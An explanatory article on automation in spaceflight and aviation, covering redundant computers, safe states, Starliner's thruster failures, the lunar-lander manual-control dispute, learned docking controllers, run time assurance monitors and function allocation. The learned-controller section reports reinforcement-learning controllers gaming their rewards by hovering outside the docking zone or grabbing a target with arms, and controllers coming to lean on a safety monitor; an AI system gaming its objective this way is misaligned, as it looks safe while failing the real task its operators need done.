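A disagreement between two sensors reveals a fault but not which sensor is wrong. That is enough for a function that can switch off. A computer that must keep working, like the one that stabilises a modern fighter, needs at least a third measurement or some other way to identify the faulty sensor.

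A backup also has to avoid the fault that disabled the first machine. When Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew, in June 1996, it carried two units for measuring its motion, both running the same software, which could not handle a number larger than its designers had expected. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight.

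Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 flights and has an equally reliable backup. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same flight about once in 100 million flights. If 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both machines, they fail together about once in a million flights, or 100 times as often, so the shared causes matter far more than the reliability of either machine.

Writing the software twice helps, but less than it would if the two versions failed independently. In the 1980s, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance, partly because the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

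The Space Shuttle had four computers running the same flight software during launch and landing, and a fifth running separately written software. The crew could switch to the fifth by pressing a button on the hand controller, but never needed to in flight. This let the crew control the transfer without having to fly. The switch has to be automatic if the pilot is unconscious or has only a second to press the button. An automatic switch can also go wrong, so engineers have to test it as thoroughly as the backup.

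If the pilot can oversee the manoeuvre but not fly it, only a second machine can finish it when the first fails. A second machine is also the most expensive fallback, so retreating instead is attractive whenever the vehicle can do so.

### A state that leaves time

A spacecraft near a station can reach a safe state by stopping at a hold point, backing away or drifting on a path that misses the station for at least a day. Stopping and backing away need working thrusters, so designers plan the approach to ensure that, for as long as possible, a spacecraft that loses thrust is already on a safe path. This no longer works in the last few metres, because a spacecraft moving towards the port will reach it even if every thruster fails.

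An aircraft cannot stop, but it can usually climb away from the ground or fly level. Flying level is safe only while the fuel lasts and the people on board can breathe. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus, and the pilots passed out. The autopilot followed the planned route to Athens and then circled at about 34,000 ft until the engines ran out of fuel. All 121 people on board died. Holding altitude would have kept a conscious crew from hitting a mountain, but this crew needed to descend. The right safe state therefore depends on the pilot's condition as well as the aircraft's.

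Safe states also make handback more practical. The cosmonaut who docked Progress MS-33 by hand took over a stationary ship after two days' notice, which avoided most of the difficulties that Bainbridge describes. But handback only works if the pilot can fly the remaining stage.

### Starliner, June 2024

Boeing's Starliner combined manual flying, waiting and automatic control when five of its thrusters failed on the way to the space station. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that the failures forced the commander, Butch Wilmore, to fly the capsule by hand.

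Wilmore later said he held the capsule steady while it lost more thrusters, until he no longer had full control. He was also unsure whether it could return safely to Earth. Mission control then asked him to take his hands off the controls while engineers on the ground reset the thrusters. Four of the five recovered, and the capsule docked automatically, more than an hour later than planned.

Wilmore flew the capsule by hand to keep it close to the station while the ground team worked on the thruster fault, which his flying could not fix. The team could do this because the capsule was moving slowly and a delay of an hour did no harm. Wilmore was a former Navy test pilot who had trained extensively to fly Starliner by hand, so the flight is weak evidence of how a less practised crew would have coped.

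The capsule also leaked helium from seven of its eight manifolds, the pipework that supplies gas to pressurise its propellant. NASA eventually decided not to bring Wilmore and his crewmate Suni Williams home in Starliner, which landed without a crew. They stayed on the station, which served as a much longer-lasting safe state, and returned in a SpaceX capsule.

In early 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to Spaceflight Now, the investigation found three root causes: NASA's hands-off contract had limited the agency's knowledge of the capsule's development, Boeing had not supervised its suppliers closely enough, and NASA's commercial crew programme had put its contractors' success ahead of technical rigour. By June, NASA and Boeing were still dealing with overheating in the housings around the thrusters. The crew had improvised to make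 up for a fault that better ground testing might have revealed.

### The dispute over lunar landers

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, and it disagrees with NASA about how much of a fallback the crew should be during the landing. NASA requires crewed vehicles to offer both manual and automatic control in all phases of flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). In March 2026, NASA's Inspector General, its internal auditor, reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether SpaceX's approach met this requirement, and that NASA's tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend".

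"Manual control" could mean at least three things during a landing. The astronauts might fly the lander by setting its attitude and rate of descent while a computer works out which thrusters to fire. They might redirect it by choosing another landing site and letting the computer fly there. Or they might only be able to abort and return to orbit.

| What the crew can do | Problem it solves | What still has to work |
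|---|---|---|
| Fly | The automatic guidance fails or heads for the wrong place | Engines, flight control computer, displays and a capable pilot |
| Redirect | The crew sees a boulder or crater at the landing site | All of the above except the pilot's flying skill, plus the automatic guidance |
| Abort | The landing has become too dangerous | Engines, enough propellant and guidance back to orbit |

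Under NASA's 2008 human-rating rules, manual control meant that the crew could bypass the automatic guidance and fly any path within the vehicle's capabilities, though their commands could still go through the flight control computer. Choosing among options offered by the guidance did not count. The rules exempted part of the launch through the atmosphere. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* describes the current requirement more loosely, as allowing the crew to override automated systems during descent. If NASA still applies the 2008 definition, an abort button or a choice of landing sites would not meet it.

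The Apollo lander offered all three kinds of control. The commander could move the computer's chosen landing point, or set the lander's attitude by hand while the computer adjusted the engine to hold the rate of descent he had selected. The lander also had a separate guidance computer for aborts. According to Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026), all the crews who landed used manual control to complete the landing. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong flew past a field of boulders that the automatic guidance was heading for. Because Apollo's computer could not detect boulders, this is good evidence for letting astronauts choose where to land, but weaker evidence that they need to fly there themselves.

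The Inspector General argues for manual control on grounds of crew survival. ArcaMax quotes the audit as calling it "a key element" of the lander's human-rating certification. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that NASA could not rescue a stranded crew, so the astronauts would have to deal with any failure using what they had on board. NASA waived the manual control requirement for Crew Dragon, but SpaceX had already flown the cargo version of that capsule for years, and Starship will have far less relevant flight experience.

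Lega Nerd reports that astronauts can fly Crew Dragon by hand using its touchscreens. This is consistent with a waiver if the waiver covered only some phases of flight or some ways of meeting the requirement.

SpaceX wants to rely almost entirely on automatic guidance for the lunar landing. There are good arguments for this, though they may not be SpaceX's own. The company has landed its Falcon 9 boosters automatically hundreds of times. Starship will be 171 ft (52 m) tall, compared with 23 ft for the Apollo lander, and the Inspector General warns that it could tip over on rough ground. The pilot will therefore need to keep it upright and nearly stop its sideways motion by touchdown, from a cabin high above the surface. Astronauts who have to take over at that point will face the kind of handback Bainbridge warned against.

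The lander also has little time to retreat near the surface. If its engines stopped while it hovered at 100 m, it would hit the ground in about 11 seconds, and from 30 m in about six. Manual control wouldn't help unless the engines restarted. If only the guidance failed, a second computer could respond sooner than a surprised astronaut, but it might make the same error about the terrain as the first.

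A sensible compromise would let the crew redirect or abort the landing throughout the descent, and fly by hand where simulator tests showed they could do so safely. A second computer with different software would cover the last few seconds. The strict 2008 definition would still rule this out unless NASA granted a waiver for the final part of the landing. Whether that waiver would be reasonable depends mostly on how well astronauts perform in a realistic simulator of the actual vehicle, including when they have to take over without warning.

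The two sides don't have long to settle this. The Inspector General warned that unless they agree before the critical design review, when NASA examines the detailed design, automation could become the only way to land without late and expensive changes. Pressure to meet the schedule could also lead SpaceX to ask for a waiver. SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA agreed to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply to the lander. Blue Origin, which is building a rival lander, had not yet made its main decisions about manual control.

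The Inspector General's office still described the dispute as unresolved in May. In October, NASA announced updated contracts that add two demonstrations of Starship's crew cabin and new tests of Blue Origin's lander with people in the control loop. NASA did not say in the announcement whether the companies have met the manual control requirement. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, NASA plans to wait as long as possible before choosing which lander will carry the first crew.

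That same month, NASA's independent safety panel said it would recommend re-examining the plans for the first landing. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that NASA requires only one uncrewed landing test, which must include an engine restart but not a return to orbit, and that the crew would have fewer ways to abort than Apollo crews had. Astronauts will dock with a Starship in Earth orbit in 2027, but it will have no crew cabin, so they won't be able to try out its controls.

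## Learned controllers and the limits placed around them

Engineers wrote the rules that ATV and Auto GCAS follow, so they can trace each action back to the design. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead. It is usually a neural network, a program that turns measurements into commands using thousands of numbers set during training.

The main attraction of a learned controller in an emergency is speed. Model predictive control, a common conventional method, plans the next part of the approach from a physics model and recalculates the plan at every step, which can be too much computation for a small spacecraft's computer. A neural network does nearly all its computing during training. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) reports that every trained controller tested on space-grade processors could produce a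 command in well under a second.

A learned controller can also handle situations that nobody scripted, if they are similar enough to those in its training. Engineers use learning for vision tasks too, such as camera-based pose estimation, because it is hard to write rules that recognise a spacecraft in every light.

Designers who use a learned controller lose the ability to read its behaviour from its design. Suppose a network receives 13 numbers describing a ship's position, speed, attitude and rotation, passes them through two layers of 256 units, and produces six thrust and turning commands. It contains about 71,000 adjustable numbers, none of which means anything by itself. The same measurements normally produce the same commands, but engineers have to run the network to find out what those commands are.

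Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically how a network will behave. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), including a proof developed with researchers at Stanford. The proof showed that a network docking a spacecraft in two dimensions would always reach the other spacecraft from anywhere in a set region, and would never arrive too fast. Such proofs still work only for simple motion and networks with few inputs.

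### Training a controller to dock

Most learned docking controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. At each step it receives the state (where the ship is and how it is moving relative to the port) and chooses an action, such as firing a thruster. It then receives a reward, a score for how well things are going. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected total:

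*r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

Here *r₀* is the reward now, *r₁* the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. The controller may need thousands or millions of attempts, and most of the early ones are bad, so engineers train it in simulation.

Designers can easily write a reward that produces the wrong behaviour. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite. They began with an existing method in which breaking a safety limit reduces the value of all later rewards. If each step in breach cuts that value by 30%, ten such steps reduce it to about 3% of normal. The speed limit was strictest close to the port, so the controller could collect more reward by hovering just outside that area. In tests it obeyed the safety limits very well, but it entered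 the docking corridor in only 3.7% of attempts and never completed a docking.

The researchers added a second score for being at the port with the right speed and attitude, and did not let breaches of the limits reduce it. The new controller completed 79.4% of its dockings. Overall compliance with the limits fell slightly, from 97.1% to 94.5%, because the new controller pointed away from the target more often. A controller trained without safety limits succeeded even more often, but broke the docking speed limit 12 times as often as the new one.

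### Results in simulation and on the ground

Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rate in recent work, on a harder task. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, they trained one network to fly a two-armed spacecraft to a tumbling cube, grip it and stop its rotation. The arms ended in flat discs that held the cube by friction alone. The cube was 25 cm wide, weighed 15 to 45 kg and turned at up to 14° per second about each axis. The controller was not given the cube's mass and had only noisy estimates of its motion.

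The learned controller succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. It also handled shapes that were not in its training and a tenfold range of masses. The designers suppressed the arm commands until the ship was close, because the controller would otherwise take a shortcut and use the arms to grab the cube and pull it in, instead of flying the ship to the cube.

Five failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. That range allows only for chance, and the real rate could be much higher if the simulated contact forces are wrong. The trials also used a 45 kg cube, and the discs could damage or fail to hold a crewed spacecraft of several tonnes.

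Combining learning with a conventional method may work better than learning alone. *MPC-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Space Robotic Control* (2025) simulated docking by a tanker whose sloshing fuel pushed it off course. Two learned controllers succeeded in 78% and 81% of attempts by themselves. Combining each type of learning with model predictive control raised the rates to 92% and 96%.

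These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because studies define success differently. Arora and colleagues required the CubeSat to stay within 1 cm of its goal for 100 consecutive steps, moving at less than 1 cm per second. In *Reinforcement Learning based 6-DoF Maneuvers for Microgravity Intravehicular Docking* (2025), a simulated robot inside the space station had to hold its position and attitude for only five steps.

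A success rate also doesn't measure fuel use. The AFRL team trained controllers to inspect another satellite under many weightings of fuel, safety and completing the inspection, so that an operator could choose the balance. These controllers used significantly less fuel than ordinary learned controllers and still inspected the satellite well. A pilot short of oxygen might instead choose to use more fuel to save time.

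Real thrusters, sensors and computers never behave exactly as they do in a simulation. Engineers can prepare a controller for these differences by varying masses, delays and sensor errors during training. Arora and colleagues also tested their controller, without retraining, on a laboratory platform that floats on air above a flat floor. The platform's thrusters could only switch on or off, five times a second. They could not hold it within the 2° tolerance used in training without too much jerking, so the researchers allowed nearly 6° in the tests. The platform moves in only two directions and turns about one axis, so its task is simpler than docking in orbit.

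### Run time assurance

Designers who cannot read a controller's behaviour from its design can still limit what it does. Run time assurance puts a separate monitor between the controller and the thrusters. At each step:

1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether that command would keep the ship within a safe set, meaning all the combinations of position, speed and other quantities that the designers allow.
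3. If it would, the command goes to the thrusters unchanged.
4. If it would not, the monitor either makes the smallest change that keeps the ship safe or switches to a backup controller.

AFRL describes Auto GCAS as a switching monitor because it replaces the pilot's commands with a recovery manoeuvre. The monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the controller can be a person, a conventional autopilot or a neural network.

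McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, set out the mathematics of the smallest change. Each safety limit has a margin *h*, which is positive when the ship is inside the limit and zero at its edge. The monitor picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies:

*dh/dt + αh ≥ 0*

The first term is how fast the margin is changing, and *α* limits how fast it may shrink. If *α* is 0.2 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 20% of its current size per second, so the ship can move toward the limit but must do so more slowly as it gets closer.

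Arora and colleagues' speed limit makes a useful example. In their study, the CubeSat had to stay below 0.05 m/s within 0.5 m of its goal. Suppose a designer extends this outwards, so that the limit rises by 0.04 m/s for every extra metre of distance *d*:

*speed limit = 0.05 + 0.04 × (d − 0.5)*

At 3 m, the limit is 0.15 m/s. The margin *h* is the limit minus the closing rate *v*. As the ship moves in, the limit falls by 0.04*v* every second, so the highest acceleration *u* that the monitor can allow towards the port is:

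*u ≤ 0.2h − 0.04v*

The table applies this at 3 m. A negative acceleration means braking.

| Closing rate | Highest acceleration allowed | Controller proposes | Thrusters deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | +6 mm/s² | +5 mm/s² | +5 mm/s² |
| 0.14 m/s | −3.6 mm/s² | +5 mm/s² | −3.6 mm/s² |
| 0.14 m/s | −3.6 mm/s² | −6 mm/s² | −6 mm/s² |

The same command to speed up is acceptable at 0.10 m/s but not at 0.14 m/s. At 0.14 m/s the ship is still below the limit, but one more second of acceleration would take it to 0.145 m/s, above the limit of just over 0.144 m/s at its new distance. A switching monitor that looked one second ahead would also reject the command, but it might then brake with full thrust. Such a monitor is simpler to build and test, though it interrupts the approach more.

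A limit like this also gives the person overseeing the docking more time. The ship would cover the last 3 m in 20 seconds at a constant 0.15 m/s, but would take about 37 seconds if it followed the shrinking limit exactly.

### What the monitor cannot guarantee

A separate monitor does not protect against a bad reading if it shares the controller's sensors. If the ship in the example is closing at 0.14 m/s but its sensors read 0.10 m/s, the monitor will let it speed up and break the limit within a second. Designers can add a buffer, but to cover an error of 0.04 m/s they would have to cut the final limit from 0.05 to 0.01 m/s. The last half metre would then take at least 50 seconds instead of ten.

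The limits may also be wrong for the vehicle. A ceiling of 0.05 m/s suits a CubeSat, but the docking standard for crewed ships calls for a closing rate of 0.05 to 0.10 m/s at first contact. A monitor with the CubeSat's limit would hold a crewed ship at or below the bottom of that range, so the ports might not latch.

Sometimes no safe command is left. Suppose the ship can brake at no more than 10 mm/s², and a sensor fault lets it get within 3 m of the port at 0.30 m/s. It needs 4.5 m to stop, so it will hit the port at about 0.17 m/s even if the monitor orders full braking immediately. Designers must therefore choose limits that the thrusters can always meet. In this example, following the limit at speeds above 0.25 m/s would take more braking than the ship has, so the designer would need to cap the speed there.

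Two limits can also conflict, for example when turning an antenna towards Earth would point a camera at the Sun. When no command satisfies every limit, McQuinn and colleagues let the monitor relax the less important ones, at a heavy mathematical penalty. Somebody has to rank the limits by importance beforehand.

A controller can keep the spacecraft safe without completing the docking. Arora and colleagues' hovering controller would rarely trigger a speed monitor, but it would never get a sick crew to the station. A designer who needs the docking completed has to provide a backup controller that can do it, as well as a monitor that prevents collisions.

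Training with a monitor can make the controller worse. The AFRL team found that controllers trained with run time assurance came to depend on the monitor in risky situations, unless the reward penalised them whenever it intervened. Such a controller might look safe in every test but become dangerous if the monitor failed.

### The operator's part

AFRL's STARS programme planned for a person to supervise the satellite without approving each command. Hobbs and colleagues describe an interface on which the operator chooses a trained controller, ranks the safety limits by dragging tiles, and sets their values. A timeline shows when the monitor intervened and why. If the operator doesn't like what the satellite is doing, they can override it with scripted commands.

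This gives the operator control over limits they can understand instead of over the opaque network. The team had also hoped to let operators adjust the controller's priorities during a mission, but the method was not mature enough. They designed the interface with advice from US Space Force personnel and left testing how it affects operators' trust and understanding to future work.

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, put non-pilots in a flight simulator with an automated pilot on a maritime surveillance mission. With one version, the person had to step in to keep the aircraft away from danger. Another version avoided danger itself, which reduced damage to the aircraft but made missions longer. How well people understood the situation depended on their workload.

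*Safety with Agency* (2025) compared 83 drivers in a motor-racing task. Some had no safety filter, some had one that intervened only at the last moment and ignored the driver's input, and others had one that intervened smoothly and took that input into account. The smooth filter did better on comfort and the drivers' sense of control. These drivers could steer for themselves, so the study is better evidence about shared control than about a person who can only watch.

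### Readiness levels and a test in orbit

Engineers also need a way to judge when a learned controller is ready to fly. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scales developed by a group from the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, one for the technology and one for people's trust in it. The table shortens both and uses the paper's example of a learned docking controller for most of the technology levels.

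| Level | Readiness of the technology | Readiness of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company has the idea | The designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 2 | It docks a simple point mass in simulation | The designer understands what it does |
| 3 | It handles rotation, with a prototype monitor | A tester accepts and understands it |
| 4 | It works in a detailed simulation that includes contact | The tester does so in varied conditions, including likely errors |
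| 5 | It runs in real time on a stand-in for the spacecraft | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation |
| 6 | It runs on the actual flight hardware | The operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | In orbit, it practises docking with a simulated target | The operator does so in real operations |
| 8 | It has passed all formal tests, including stress tests | The operator does so in varied conditions, including known errors |
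| 9 | It has worked on missions in several programmes | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

A system can be at different levels on the technology and trust scales. High trust in an immature controller leads to overconfidence, while low trust in a mature one may mean nobody uses it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' cube-catching controller is probably no higher than level 4 for technology, since it has worked only in simulation. Strong simulation results cannot raise its trust level much, because the upper trust levels require operators to work with it.

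In October 2026, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues described in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* how engineers might move up these levels. They start from the problem that organisations won't trust learned controllers without more tests, but won't allow those tests until they trust the controllers more. They propose adding real parts in stages. The controller runs first in simulation, then on the flight processor, then with real control hardware, and finally in orbit. At each stage its commands affect a simulated or real spacecraft, so engineers can see how the consequences of its decisions build up.

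They applied this to a network that was developed from the STARS research and chose where a CubeSat should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware. The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and revealed an error in how those commands were calculated.

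In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from its target when the Sun came too close, as intended. The flight data closely matched simulations that the team ran afterwards from the satellite's actual starting conditions. This flight evidence is for pointing a satellite, where an error might lose some power or a radio contact. An error in a docking approach could cause a collision.

The researchers also tested a watchdog, a statistical model that monitors the network's internal activity and predicts when the network will perform badly. On the flight data, its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor moved outside the 30° limit. A warning that early would give an overseer time to act, but it came in a slow and familiar situation. A thruster that sticks 10 m from a port leaves far less time. The paper leaves the performance of the run time assurance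 to later work, so it does not show how well the monitor worked in orbit.

People can also review a network's decisions before letting it act on them. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) suggests feeding a controller recorded data from an earlier satellite so that operators can judge its responses. It also proposes a mission in which the onboard software and teams of students would respond to the same events.

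### The X-62A missile-evasion flights

Learned controllers have gone further in aircraft, where a pilot can sit on board and take over. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, to evade missiles in a series of flights the previous autumn. The missiles were simulated, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). The project, called Have Remy, involved students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School.

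The engineers trained dozens of controllers in simple, randomised simulations and moved the best ones to more realistic simulators. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that training used billions of simulated missions but took only hours. At least five controllers then flew about half a dozen live flights, covering more than 100 test points.

According to Aerospace America, the two people on board took off by hand, chose a controller and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The AI then flew the aircraft until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded the safety parameters. The crew then took over again and either landed or set up another run.

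Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar, but a fighter pilot would not recognise some of them as missile evasion. In one case, the controller turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. An observer who knows only the standard manoeuvres cannot easily tell an unusual escape from a fault, but can still check height, speed and acceleration against fixed limits.

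The limits on a learned controller have to protect the crew as well as the aircraft. People tolerate only about 2 or 3 g of force from feet to head. A controller trained only to escape missiles has not been trained to stay within that tolerance, so it could incapacitate the pilot who is supposed to take over from it.

The flights tested whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and the participants and Lockheed Martin agreed that it did. They were not meant to measure how often the AI escaped, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Both the participants and Lockheed Martin had worked on the project, so an independent test with published error rates would be stronger evidence. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced eight more X-62A flights, with 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live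 target. These used data from a real sensor, which the missile tests had not required.

The X-62A crews were healthy, alert and able to fly the aircraft themselves. Their ability to take over made it reasonable to test an unproven controller, but a pilot who needed the controller because they could not fly would be unable to take over.

### Language models as spacecraft operators

Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025), in *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, large language models of the kind behind chatbots, to steer a spacecraft in a spaceflight video game. The models received the ship's data as text and replied with text commands. Such models already have general knowledge and may need far less simulated practice than a controller trained from scratch.

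Carrasco, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain*, extended the idea to models that also interpret images. Zucchelli, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers*, trained language models further to change orbits, manoeuvre near the Moon and land. All three studies were done on the ground, and none tested a language model flying a real spacecraft. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so its results are a poor guide to what a newer one could do.

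A language model's response time is a problem even when its answers are correct. A model that takes one second to answer adds one second to the effective time delay, which makes steady steering much harder. It would therefore be better suited to choosing a hold point or explaining a fault than to firing thrusters in the last few metres.

Other work keeps the language model further from the controls. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) uses language to guide trajectory planning, and a person or a conventional method could check the resulting trajectory before the ship moves. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses the model only on the ground, to propose, run and analyse the experiments that produce and test a controller. Because the model never commands the vehicle, slow responses are acceptable, and engineers can check the controller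 before a crew depends on it.

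## A procedure for assigning subtasks, applied to a tumbling spacecraft

Somebody has to decide which subtasks to give a controller, whether it follows written rules or learned its behaviour in training. When a pilot can oversee a manoeuvre but not fly it, the Fitts list of what people and machines do best shows that a machine should steer. It does not show what the pilot should do meanwhile or what happens if the machine stops.

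### Objections to the Fitts list, and a defence

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reviews 60 years of objections to the list and then defends it. In one of the oldest objections, Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines ends with designers replacing people with machines. To compare a pilot with a machine, a designer has to describe the pilot's work in machine terms, such as speed, force and accuracy. Once engineers can describe a task that precisely, they can usually build a machine that does it better. Jordan saw people and machines as complementary instead, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse.

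In the 1980s Price and others pointed out that the list doesn't help when neither a person nor a machine can do a task well, or when both can. Both situations occur in docking. In strong glare, an astronaut and a vision program may both be unable to determine which way a plain cylinder is facing, so the designer should plan to wait for better light. Either a trained pilot or a computer can fly the last few metres in good conditions, so the designer needs another reason to choose between them. The entries are also very general, so a designer who reads that people are good at "judgment" still doesn't know whether a pilot can judge a closing rate from 200 m.

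In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) object to the whole approach. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for such lists.) They argue that automation changes how people work, so a designer cannot hand one task to a machine and expect the rest of the job to stay the same. The ATV crew, for example, had a new job rather than ordinary piloting with the steering removed. Dekker and Woods think designers should spend less effort on who does what and more on how people and machines can work together.

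*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* gives their argument some experimental support. In its flight simulator, automating weapon release, which was part of one task, affected two others. Pilots responded more slowly to a monitoring task (3.81 s on average, against 3.28 s) but steered more accurately, although the computer did not control the steering. The trials lasted only four to six minutes, so they provide little evidence about boredom or loss of skill.

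De Winter and Dodou accept that the list leaves out a great deal, including fatigue, motivation and changes over time. They defend it as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions people have already automated, not to guide engineers. They judge it by six criteria and find it plausible, consistent with existing knowledge, understandable, simple, accurate and general. They argue that more elaborate methods tend to cover only narrow situations, and that theories of complementarity don't specify whether to automate a particular function. They also point out that the 1951 report itself contains warnings about pilots losing their skills and about expecting people to take over when a machine breaks down.

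This is a reasonable defence of the list as a description, but it helps a designer less. A theory can fit past decisions even if those decisions were bad. Engineers have also been reading the list for decades, so it may fit their designs partly because it influenced them. Some entries are also out of date, because computers now compete with people at several kinds of perception and inductive reasoning. The list is still useful for a first check. If a manoeuvre requires a reaction faster than any person's, a machine has to perform the manoeuvre.

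### From single tasks to a team

Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, describe a study their company did for the US Department of Defense. The department's rules required designers to allocate functions deliberately, but the study found no system in which they had done so systematically throughout. The company then developed a method for nuclear control rooms, which Price and Pulliam thought would also suit spacecraft.

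The method begins with the clearest cases. A machine must do a subtask if regulations require it, if people cannot survive in the environment, or if the system has to react faster than a person can. A person may have to do a subtask that involves developing a strategy, detecting patterns or weighing values. The designers then divide the remaining subtasks according to who seems better suited. They treat the result as a hypothesis, checking it against human abilities and asking whether an operator would accept the job that remains. If it fails either test, they revise it.

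An allocation can fail even when each assignment looks right. A person who can do each task separately may be unable to do them all at once, especially when an emergency suddenly adds work. Dividing the work also creates more of it, because people and machines have to exchange information and wait for each other. The division also has to suit the vehicle's physics. If a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch while an autothrottle controls its speed, each disturbs what the other is controlling. Designers need to consider all this before they build the software and displays, because redesigning them later may be so expensive that the crew gets a new procedure or extra training instead.

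In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) provide a way to find the work that dividing a task creates. They distinguish hard dependencies, where one party cannot do the job without the other, from soft ones, where help only improves the result. A pilot who cannot steer accurately enough has a hard dependency on the computer. A computer that can dock by itself has a soft dependency on an astronaut if it may still benefit from the astronaut's warning about glare. Meeting one dependency can create another. In their example, a guide dog helps a blind person get around, but the person has to tell the dog where to go.

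To analyse these relationships, the designer makes a table of subtasks and gives each possible performer a colour:

- Green means they can do the subtask.
- Yellow means they can do it, but not reliably.
- Orange means they can do only part of it.
- Red means they cannot do it.

The designer also rates how everyone else could help. In these ratings, red means they can't help, orange that their help is essential, yellow that it improves reliability, and green that it improves efficiency. An astronaut might be rated red as the performer of a difficult docking but yellow as the computer's helper. The Fitts list would show only that the computer steers better.

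Johnson and colleagues also name three things people and machines need to work together. Each must be able to see the relevant facts about the other's state (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence it (directability). For someone overseeing a docking, this means independent evidence, a plan announced in advance and a command that still works.

### An eight-step procedure

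The procedure below combines these methods with the evidence on docking, cockpits and takeovers. Parts marked "Synthesis" combine separate findings and do not come from a published allocation method.

| Step | What the designer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the subtasks, with the precision and time each one needs | Price and Pulliam, with the time and precision added as synthesis |
| 2 | Compare each subtask with the limits of human perception, timing and the body | Price and Pulliam |
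| 3 | Test whether a display or control aid would bring it within those limits | Synthesis, mainly from docking simulators |
| 4 | Assign who or what executes it | Price and Pulliam |
| 5 | Assign the trigger: who or what starts it, and on what evidence | Synthesis, mainly from Inagaki's work on authority |
| 6 | Specify the overseer's evidence and veto window | Evidence from Johnson and colleagues; veto test is synthesis |
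| 7 | Specify the fallback | Synthesis, mainly from Bainbridge |
| 8 | Test the whole team, and go back if anything fails | Price and Pulliam |

In step 1, the designer decides how finely to divide the work. Huang, She and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation*, suggest keeping actions together if switching between performers would be too burdensome. For example, changing pilots between matching a port's rotation and closing the last few metres could ruin both, even though they may look like separate subtasks.

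Their framework also includes simple rules for step 2. In one example, a person's suitability for a task falls to 40 if time is marginal and to zero if it is inadequate. Another rule ends the task if the temperature is too high even for the machine. The numbers are only illustrations, but the second rule covers a case that is easy to miss when comparing abilities, where neither a person nor a machine should attempt the task.

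*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Eric Johnson's NASA-funded study at Georgia Tech, offers useful measures for step 8. It simulated airline arrivals under four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual. Besides workload and the success of the flight, it measured how often the automation interrupted the pilot, whether the automation operated outside the conditions it was designed for, and where the pilot was responsible for something the automation controlled. In a docking, the last measure would identify a crew who are officially responsible for a capture they cannot stop.

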